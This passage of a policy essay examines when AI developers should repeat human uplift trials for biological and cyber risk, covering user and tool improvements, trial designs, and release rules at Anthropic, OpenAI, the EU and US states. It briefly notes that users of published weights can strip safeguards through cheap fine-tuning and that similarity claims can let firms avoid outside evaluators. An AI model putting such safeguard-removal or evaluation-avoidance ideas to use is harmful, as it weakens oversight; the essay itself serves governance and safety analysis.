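| Publishing the weights | Later users remove safeguards, add skill and supply documents | The developer's own worst-case fine-tuning, repeated for each generation, with a margin against a model from a human study |
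| Distillation from one teacher, with no later training | The student beats its teacher at some tasks, or makes up for lower ability with cheap repeated attempts | Tests of the student itself, at equal cost as well as equal numbers of attempts |
| Distillation from several teachers, or with later training | Abilities, or combinations of them, that no teacher had | The same tests as for a point release, plus tasks that require the combined abilities |

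## Changes in users and tools, and small human studies that check for them

A human study can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the results also depend on how well people use AI, what they can do without it and what other software they can connect to it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating each trial as evidence about one configuration of model, users and task.

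Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. One pointed out that a trial measures how well people use a model now, but a safety decision often depends on how well they will use it after a few more years of practice.

### Users who get more out of the same model

Another interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected a complete beginner to benefit little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants' use of models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Those who used the models more or uploaded more images weren't clearly more successful at growing cells. However, the confidence interval for heavier use (an odds ratio between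 0.71 and 2.73) includes a large benefit. Struggling participants may also have used the models more, which would hide a benefit.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours that experienced programmers spent with an AI code editor. Neither study tested the effect of six months of practice.

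A developer can keep a result valid for longer by giving participants some of the skill that later users will have, which leaves those users less room to outdo them. Most people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, wanted participants to have training or experience with AI if the study aimed to measure a model's greatest possible effect. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5 by pairing biologists with specialists in using language models.

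The same standard points out that people with access to several models can ask one to check another's work. A competitor's new model could therefore help people achieve more with an old one.

### A control group with better free tools

Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so researchers have to decide whether the control group may see them. Hong and colleagues blocked them. Becker and colleagues banned generative AI in their control condition but still allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background. Blocking AI completely measures what a model adds to the web without AI tools, while allowing ordinary search measures what it adds to the tools people already have. The second figure will shrink as free tools improve.

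A model's uplift ratio can fall even as the danger grows. Suppose 5% of people finish a task without the reference model and 10% finish with it, an uplift ratio of 2. Free tools then improve, and 8% finish without it. If 12% finish with a successor, its uplift ratio is only 1.5, so it looks less dangerous than the reference model even though more people succeed with it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by reporting success rates as well as ratios and by keeping the rules for the control group the same across studies.

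Keeping those rules also gets harder as AI spreads. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding those four didn't change any conclusion. A control group that can't easily avoid AI would make the model look less helpful than it is.

### Better tools for an unchanged model

A model usually works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an early estimate of how much additional training and better scaffolds could improve a model's performance. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of tasks and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then gave the June version better prompts,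 more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The rise from 5% to 30% came from changing the model's weights, so it shows what a successor can gain from further training. Only the last eight points were gained without changing the weights. METR warned that its tasks weren't tests of dangerous capabilities and that it had tried only a few techniques. It had also chosen tasks of medium difficulty, which may have exaggerated the differences.

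More recently, METR (2026) also found little benefit from a different scaffold. It compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. Claude Code and Codex didn't give Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffolds did.

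These results suggest that a second competent team may add little to a good scaffold. However, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that on a public leaderboard of AI agents, the choice of scaffold sometimes mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate what a model can do. When it gave models larger budgets on seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25%, according to The Decoder. The newest models gained the most, but older models also gained substantially in cyber tests. As computing gets cheaper, users can therefore get more from the tested model for the same money.

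Goemans (2026) calls improvements of this kind "non-model gains" and argues that they make model-by-model regulation of AI less effective. These gains could be especially large if a tool fixes the weakness that limited people in the human study. Sequence errors were one such weakness in the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific systems, such as Biomni Lab, that make significantly fewer of them.

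A developer can check for better tools without recruiting anyone by rerunning the reference model's automated tests every few months with the best current scaffold and a generous budget. In its guidelines for such tests, METR suggests adding a margin for later improvements and afterwards comparing the prediction with what the model achieved. If a developer had measured GPT-4 at 30% and allowed ten points for better tools, a later score of 38% would have been within that allowance, but 45% would have been a reason to re-examine the human result. These tests can't detect whether users have improved.

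### A human study repeated on later models

Becker and colleagues ran one of the few human studies that researchers have since repeated. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

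The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with the latest tools (METR, 2026). It again assigned tasks at random, but most of the participants were new.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning programmers | Second trial, new programmers |
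|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 (both groups) | More than 800 (both groups) |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither group's result shows on its own that AI saved time. But the results may still show a change since the first trial. For the returning programmers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of 31%. Treating the trials as independent and the intervals as 95% intervals gives an interval of roughly 5% to 50% for this drop. For the new programmers, the drop from the first trial's ratio is 19%, with an interval of about 2% to 34%. If the two trials were comparable, these drops would be evidence of a real change.

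They aren't closely comparable, and METR calls the new data an unreliable signal. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The lower pay probably made this selection worse. Many of the new programmers also worked on smaller or newer projects. Time was harder to record accurately too, because some people worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

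METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing from the study. A developer repeating an uplift trial could have the same problem. If the people who are best at using AI won't risk being assigned to the control group, the trial will underestimate what a model can do for them.

A perfect repeat would still not have shown whether better models, better tools or more experienced users were responsible. A developer can separate some of these effects by testing the reference model again alongside its successor:

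total change = (reference model now − reference model then) + (successor now − reference model now)

The first bracket covers changes in users and tools, and the second covers the change of model. Everyone in such a trial gets a model, so people who don't want to work without AI have no reason to decline to take part. Without a control group, the trial can't measure uplift over the web, but it can show whether people now get further than they did in the original study. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to recruit similar people and use the same tasks.

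METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks like those in Hong and colleagues' trial. In May 2026 it also published a survey in which technical staff estimated their own productivity gains, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. A survey is much quicker than a trial, but the programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

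### Four smaller or later studies

The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run it. A leading biology benchmark cost about the same, and the researcher describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. Much of the year went into designing and piloting tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants, and a second study could reuse some of that work.

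The table compares four alternatives with repeating the whole study before release. The time savings are rough estimates.

| Design | What it could detect | What it could miss | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one step | A change in how far people get with that step | Gains on every other step | Most of the planning and some of the eight weeks in the laboratory |
| A standing trial that adds each new model | Differences between models tested at the same time | Small differences, unless the groups are large | Most of the preparation for each new model |
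| Reusing old controls at a discount | Uplift, with fewer new participants | A change in what people can do without AI | Some recruitment, but no laboratory time |
| A full study after release | Anything the original study could, including better users and tools | Harm before the study ends | The whole wait before release |

#### Repeating one step

A developer could repeat only the task that best separated the two groups, which in the laboratory trial was growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). This would be a bridging study, like those drug companies run under the ICH E5 guideline.

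Such a study wouldn't necessarily be small. It would need about 157 people per group, twice as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting the same gap in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The true gap is also probably smaller, because the largest of five differences is likely to be partly due to chance. To rule out a 15-point rise from the reference model to its successor, a developer would need about 118 people per group if the two models were equally helpful.

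The choice of task is a bigger problem. The models of 2025 could already give people usable instructions for growing cells, but their errors hindered people in the DNA assembly task. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A successor that fixed those errors could help more people complete the whole sequence without changing the cell-growing results.

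The developer should therefore also repeat the step where the reference model did not help people enough. Choosing materials for DNA assembly is mostly computer work, so a study of that step might take days instead of weeks. It would show whether the model's advice had improved enough for a novice to use, but not whether the novice could then do the bench work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that uplift studies describe how AI changes people's behavior rather than aim for statistical power. Watching a few novices could show that they now notice a mistake that used to stop them, but it couldn't establish that their success rate is low. If none of ten people finished a task, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate would still be 26%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in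 Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, one with eight participants and one with ten.

#### A standing trial

In a platform trial, medical researchers can add new treatments while the trial is running and use one control group for all of them. In its post, METR suggests a similar "continuous" trial for AI, in which researchers keep recruiting people as companies release new models. METR says adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants.

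Sharing a control group reduces the number of people needed. With 77 people per group, testing three models in separate trials would need 462 people, while one trial with a shared control group would need 308. Each new group would still need the full eight weeks in the laboratory. But if the tasks, approvals and analysis were ready, a result might arrive about three months after a release instead of more than a year.

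The saving is smaller if the models arrive at different times. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) distinguishes concurrent controls, who take part while a treatment is in the trial, from non-concurrent controls, who took part before the treatment was added. Including the earlier controls makes the estimate more precise, but can bias it if conditions have changed. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) notes that including them can also produce too many false positives.

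Statisticians can adjust for changes over time, but the simplest methods assume that a change affects every group equally. That assumption is doubtful in studies of AI. Better web search might help everyone, while greater skill with AI would help only the groups that have a model. Recruiting some new controls with each new model and keeping one group on the reference model throughout would therefore be safer.

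Looking at early results can cause another bias. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) considers a trial in which researchers check the first treatment partway through and may drop it. If they later reuse the earlier controls to assess a second treatment without allowing for that check, their estimate can be biased. A developer that wanted early warning from a standing trial would have to plan for this bias.

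#### Reusing old controls at a discount

Researchers who don't fully trust old controls can give them less weight. One way to do this is a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

combined likelihood = L(new data) × L(old data)^a

L is the probability of the data for a given success rate. Setting a to 0 ignores the old data, and setting it to 1 gives old and new participants equal weight. For a simple success rate, the method multiplies the old counts by a.

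The laboratory trial had 76 controls, 42 of whom succeeded in growing cells. At a weight of 0.5, they count as 38 people with 21 successes. A developer that wanted the equivalent of 76 controls would need to recruit only 38 more. With 76 people in the model group, the study would need 114 new participants instead of 152, a quarter fewer.

The discount reduces the bias from outdated controls but doesn't remove it. Suppose that free tools have improved and 65% of people can now grow cells without the new model, compared with 55.3% in the original trial. Suppose also that the model adds nothing, so 65% succeed with it too. On average, the combined control rate is

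0.5 × 55.3% + 0.5 × 65% = 60.1%

The model appears to provide 4.9 points of uplift that don't exist. The bias always equals the change in the control rate multiplied by the old controls' share of the weighted total, which is half in this case.

Borrowing may still be worthwhile. In this example, the typical error in the control rate, from chance and bias combined, is about 6.8 points with the old controls and 7.7 points with the 38 new ones alone. But chance errors tend to cancel out over several studies, while a developer that kept reusing the same old controls would err in the same direction each time.

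*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) describes Bayesian methods that borrow less data from old controls when their results differ from those of new controls. With only 38 new controls, such a method would often fail to detect the change in this example, because the standard error of the difference between the old and new control rates is about 9.6 points, almost exactly the size of the change.

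If controls have improved, the old data overstate how much a model helps and cause a false alarm. If controls have become worse, for example because people have lost practice at working without AI, the old data understate the model's real uplift, which is the more dangerous error. As with an equivalence margin, a developer should choose the weight given to the old data before seeing the new results.

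#### A full study after release

METR's post proposes running full trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers would release models on the basis of automated tests and use the trials to check whether those tests were still reliable. This would avoid delaying releases, but people could use a model before anyone knew the trial's result.

If trials started every six months, a company that released a model just after one began would wait six months for the next. That trial's last session would take place about eight months after the release. If publication took another 180 days, as it did for the laboratory trial, the public would learn the result about 14 months after the release. The company could act sooner if it had access to the data.

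The proposal applies only to releases a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. METR's post also excludes cases where the danger between trials would be intolerable. It advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests probably took months to develop.

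A study done after release can also measure gains that didn't exist on release day, because users have had time to practise and other companies have had time to build tools around the model. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, recommends repeating such studies regularly to track both AI capabilities and users' skills.

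## When developers and regulators require new tests

A developer needs a rule for deciding which models to test. Companies write such rules into their safety policies, and the EU and some US states have added legal ones. Each rule has a trigger, a change in a model or its use that requires new tests. If a model doesn't set off the trigger, its developer can sell it based on older test results.

### Anthropic's 2025 rule and Claude Opus 4.1

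Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for that model explains that a model needed comprehensive testing only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had it. A model met that description if it did notably better on automated tests in risky domains, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if the developer had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities.

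Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in training methods. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computing, a model trained with that method and the original amount of computing has twice the effective compute.

Opus 4.1 followed Opus 4 by about three months, and Anthropic concluded that the new model met neither condition. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for such a model. The company voluntarily ran some automated tests but did not conduct uplift trials, expert red teaming or new tests with government partners.

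| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cyber challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |

These scores fit Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as an incremental improvement, but they don't show that the two models are equivalent. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.09 for each score on the creative biology questions. If those are 95% intervals, the results are consistent with a rise of about 0.12, a quarter of the old score.

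The rule had two good features. It compared each release with the last model to have had comprehensive testing, so small gains couldn't add up unnoticed. If two successive releases had each tripled effective compute, the second would have had nine times that of the last tested model and would have needed testing. The six-month condition also covered progress that automated tests might miss, and it applied to existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic ran human trials when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, six months after Opus 4.

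The rule could miss a quick gain in one dangerous skill, because a point release can improve much more in one domain than in general, as Opus 4.8 later did in cyber. The threshold of four times the effective compute is also less exact than it looks, because nobody has worked out how many points on a virology test, or how many extra novices finishing a task, it corresponds to.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had a similar design with different thresholds. The company aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The three-month limit might have required new tests for Opus 4.1, but the sixfold limit would have allowed larger increases in compute without new tests than Anthropic's did.

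### Anthropic's rule since 2026

Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it must now publish a risk analysis for any model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This trigger has no numerical threshold or time limit, and it requires a published analysis instead of a round of tests. Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials and other laborious work for models that don't push the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

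The comparison has also changed. A published risk analysis can rely entirely on automated tests, and Anthropic sometimes publishes one when it isn't required to. Each published analysis can raise the baseline for the next model, so a series of small improvements might never meet the trigger.

Regular Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's models at once, give the company a chance to notice this kind of drift. Outsiders have a smaller role. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, an independent party reviews a report only if the model is "highly capable" and the company has "significantly redacted" the report. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

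The table shows how Anthropic handled six releases in 2026, in order.

| Model | New human tests of biological risk | Reason given for having none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Doesn't push the frontier beyond Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | Doesn't push the frontier |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Doesn't push the frontier beyond Mythos 5 |

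Anthropic ran human tests on models that it thought advanced the frontier and skipped them on the rest. This policy is consistent and puts scarce testers where they are likely to learn most. But the decision to skip human tests depends on Anthropic's own judgement that a model is behind the frontier, which it bases mostly on automated tests.

With Sonnet 5, that judgement was easy. The model scored 0.45 on the virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and it also trailed the stronger models on most measures in the company's external tests of biological design. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and concluded, "as with that model", that it gives limited help with novel weapons to people who couldn't otherwise develop them. But Opus 4.8 had no human tests of its own, and Anthropic had cleared it by comparison with Mythos Preview. The human evidence is therefore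 two comparisons away from Sonnet 5, and an argument this indirect would be risky in a closer case.

### How Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5

Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, was a much closer case. Anthropic describes its automated results in biology as similar to those of Mythos 5 or slightly better. Opus 5 was better at predicting which RNA sequences would work, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of the gene-therapy virus task. Given these results, a strict upper-bound rule would have required new human tests.

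Anthropic nevertheless judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, partly because Opus 5 did slightly worse on most measures of the RNA task when both models could study earlier, graded attempts. The company also ran a few experiments in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project on its own. It had to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a related, nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice. In one run it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic says Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

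One run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5 provide very little evidence. If both models had a one-in-three chance of succeeding on each run, Mythos 5 would succeed and Opus 5 would fail twice about 15% of the time (1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run these experiments at scale, though it believes they reveal something that narrower tests miss.

The experiments also had no human user. A biologist who saw the model spend hours on checks could tell it to stop and produce the designs. The weakness might then matter little to a human team, and Opus 5's higher scores elsewhere would matter more. An uplift trial would have tested this, but Anthropic used the experiments as part of its reason for not running one. The company warns that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers, so a few unassisted runs are an uncertain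 guide to what a skilled team could achieve.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how the version they tested differs from the one they released. This matters here because the protein-design runs used an early snapshot, while the automated scores are the highest from several snapshots. Later training might fix a fault like excessive checking, and then the evidence that Opus 5 is weaker would no longer describe the released model. STREAM is a reporting standard, so it can reveal such a difference but doesn't require a new test.

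### OpenAI's "unexpected" increases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Incremental updates and distilled models are covered if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. For covered models, OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests and can add "deep dives", which may include work with human experts or laboratory studies.

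Publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 called for a new assessment, but OpenAI carried it out without a new human trial, relying partly on its earlier finding that o3 was below the High threshold.

The trigger for publishing weights is sensible, because the developer can't take the weights back. The trigger for updates is harder to apply. A company can't know that a capability has risen unexpectedly unless it has already tested for it. If the company trains an update to be much better at cybersecurity and succeeds, the increase is large but expected. A reading based on the rule's purpose would still cover that update, but it would be clearer to drop the requirement that the increase be unexpected.

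### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU has the most detailed public rule for relying on an earlier model. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most advanced models, whose harms could spread widely). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, according to the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties themselves are mandatory, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

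The Code, which independent experts drafted, never requires an uplift trial by name. It includes human uplift studies only in a list of possible methods. Companies must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but they needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". A company could use this provision to carry over a human study.

The Code also lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference must meet three conditions:

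1. It was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
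2. Its scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks are all equal to the reference model's or lower, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

The company can ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and what it doesn't know about the reference model.

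A company applies these conditions to each risk separately. This is better than relying on one index of general capability, because a model might be similar to its reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The comparison is also between specific versions, so a product name isn't enough to identify either model.

The second condition is less reliable than it looks. The table gives three of Anthropic's scores for known biological weapons.

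| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.802 |
| Second long virology task | 0.94 | 0.91 | Above 0.80 | 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

On these tests, Mythos 5 would easily pass a comparison with Mythos Preview, although experts judged Mythos 5 the stronger model. Sonnet 5, which nobody considers stronger than Mythos 5, outscored it on the first task and would need the allowance for minor gains. Opus 5 would need that allowance on two tests. Other automated tests showed Mythos 5's progress, so whether a model passes depends on which benchmarks a company counts as relevant. The Code doesn't specify which benchmarks count as light-weight, and Anthropic's long virology tasks might not qualify.

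The other two conditions could lead to new tests in a case like Mythos 5, but they depend on what the company knows or can reasonably foresee. Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had improved at planning and self-criticism partly because it had paid a panel of specialists to examine the model. A company that skips human tests will know of fewer differences, so it will find the third condition easier to meet.

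Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment, much as medical devices could be cleared by comparison with earlier devices that nobody had tested. This is less dangerous for AI models because the new model must score no higher than the old one, and models from mid-2025 are weak by current standards. It matters more whether a model cleared by similarity can become the reference for another. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this, but it describes the steps such a model skipped as unfinished parts of the full assessment, which suggests that the model shouldn't qualify.

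### What similarity excuses and who has to show it

If a model is similarly safe for a given risk, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. The drafters' text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also exempts the company from giving outside researchers free access to the model after release to study that risk, and from publishing a summary of its report. If the model is similarly safe for every risk, the company can also skip the update it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It still has to run its own evaluations and submit a report.

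The clause makes most sense for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together and releases all three. If the developer has shown that the largest is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, outside evaluators would probably learn little from testing those two from scratch.

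The company has to justify its claim in its report to the AI Office, condition by condition. But the exemption removes independent evaluators, who are best placed to notice that a claim of similarity is wrong. They might have found a skill that the benchmarks didn't cover, and the company avoids their evaluation by asserting that no such skill exists. AI Office staff can read the justification and ask for samples of the model's answers, but the experts who led the drafting doubted that the office had enough people for its work and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

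If a reference model loses its status, for example because it turns out to be more dangerous than the company thought, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. This provision is unusual, and it is useful because a mistake about one model can affect every model that depended on it. Six months is still a long time, given how many models a company can release in that period.

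The Code's rules for updating a report are stronger than the similarity test. A company must revise its report if the grounds for calling a model's risks acceptable have materially weakened. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists examples: further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a change in how people use it, a serious incident, or evidence that the earlier tests don't predict real behaviour. The rules therefore cover a model that stays the same while users and software improve, which a trigger based only on benchmark scores would miss. If the company deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market.

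### Modified models in European and American law

Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

This test is easy to apply and exempts thousands of small firms, but it measures compute rather than danger. For a model of a given size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens of threat-related text to try to restore knowledge they had filtered out of their models. If the original training had used 500 billion tokens, a modification would need about 167 billion to reach one third of the original compute, more than 500 times what they used. Removing a model's refusals can take even less training. The compute test would therefore miss nearly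 all the fine-tuning that matters for dangerous capabilities, so the original developer has to anticipate it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or one that it has "substantially modified". A large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The act doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. They could choose a good definition, based on dangerous capabilities rather than the amount of training, or one that is merely convenient for them. Like Anthropic's current policy, the act requires disclosure but not a new human study.

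New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the clause shows how a legislature could cover distilled models, but it may not apply. Its advantage was that it covered small models that inherit much of a large model's ability. But a cost limit has the same flaw as a compute limit, because methods get cheaper, and a distilled model that cost $4 million could be as capable as one that cost $6 million.

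### Changes that a regulator approves beforehand

All these triggers leave a company to decide, after it has built a new model, whether the change is large enough to matter. The FDA has tried a different approach for medical devices that use AI. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

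In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out how it will develop and test each change, including the data it will use and the results the changed device must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of cases. If the software fails that test, or the maker wants it to detect tumours as well, the plan does not cover the change.

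Such a plan would have settled several disputes over Anthropic's releases, because the company would have named its reference model, tests and margins before seeing any scores. It couldn't have added a metric for the best RNA sequences after Opus 4.8 did well on the old one, or used three protein-design runs to outweigh better scores for Opus 5, unless the plan had allowed it.

Frontier developers would find the first part of a plan the hardest to write. A device maker changes one product with one purpose, while further training can change a general model in unintended ways. A developer could commit in advance to how it will test an update, but could not list everything the update will do. The plan would therefore need limits on known capabilities and broad tests for unexpected changes, and any such change would put the model outside the plan.

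The EU's Code comes closest to this among the rules for frontier models. A company must state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and must update the report if one of them occurs. If the company wrote those conditions as numbers, such as a score on a particular test, they would work much like a change control plan. The Code doesn't require numbers, and no regulator has to approve the conditions before the company relies on them.

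### The case for a light rule

The main argument for a light rule is that a strict one would require more human studies than anyone could run. Two full trials a year would produce one or two results in the nine months in which three companies released at least thirteen models. The Code's drafters expected a shortage of evaluators. The Code allows a company to go ahead without qualified outsiders if it can't find any despite a search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, but the company must account for the added uncertainty. Under a strict rule, developers might meet the requirement with small, hurried trials, which would find no difference between almost any two models.

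Delaying a release for new tests can also increase risk. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 in simulated conversations. If the company had needed to run a months-long trial before releasing Opus 4.1, its customers would have kept using the more compliant Opus 4 during the trial.

Developers can also apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model needs them. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known biological weapons, because both are broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it already treated that way. Anthropic argues that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential" once the necessary protections are in place. This argument is persuasive for known weapons, because a human study that confirmed the danger would lead to safeguards the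 company has already applied, and one that found no danger would mainly let the company relax them.

The argument doesn't extend to a threshold that a developer says its model hasn't crossed. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8 and concluded that Opus 5 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. If that conclusion is wrong, the model lacks the further measures Anthropic plans for such capabilities, and a lenient testing rule has let the company skip the study most likely to reveal the mistake. Precaution also doesn't help much with a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. In both cases the developer is relying on the model's inability to help, so it has the most reason to check what people can do with the model.
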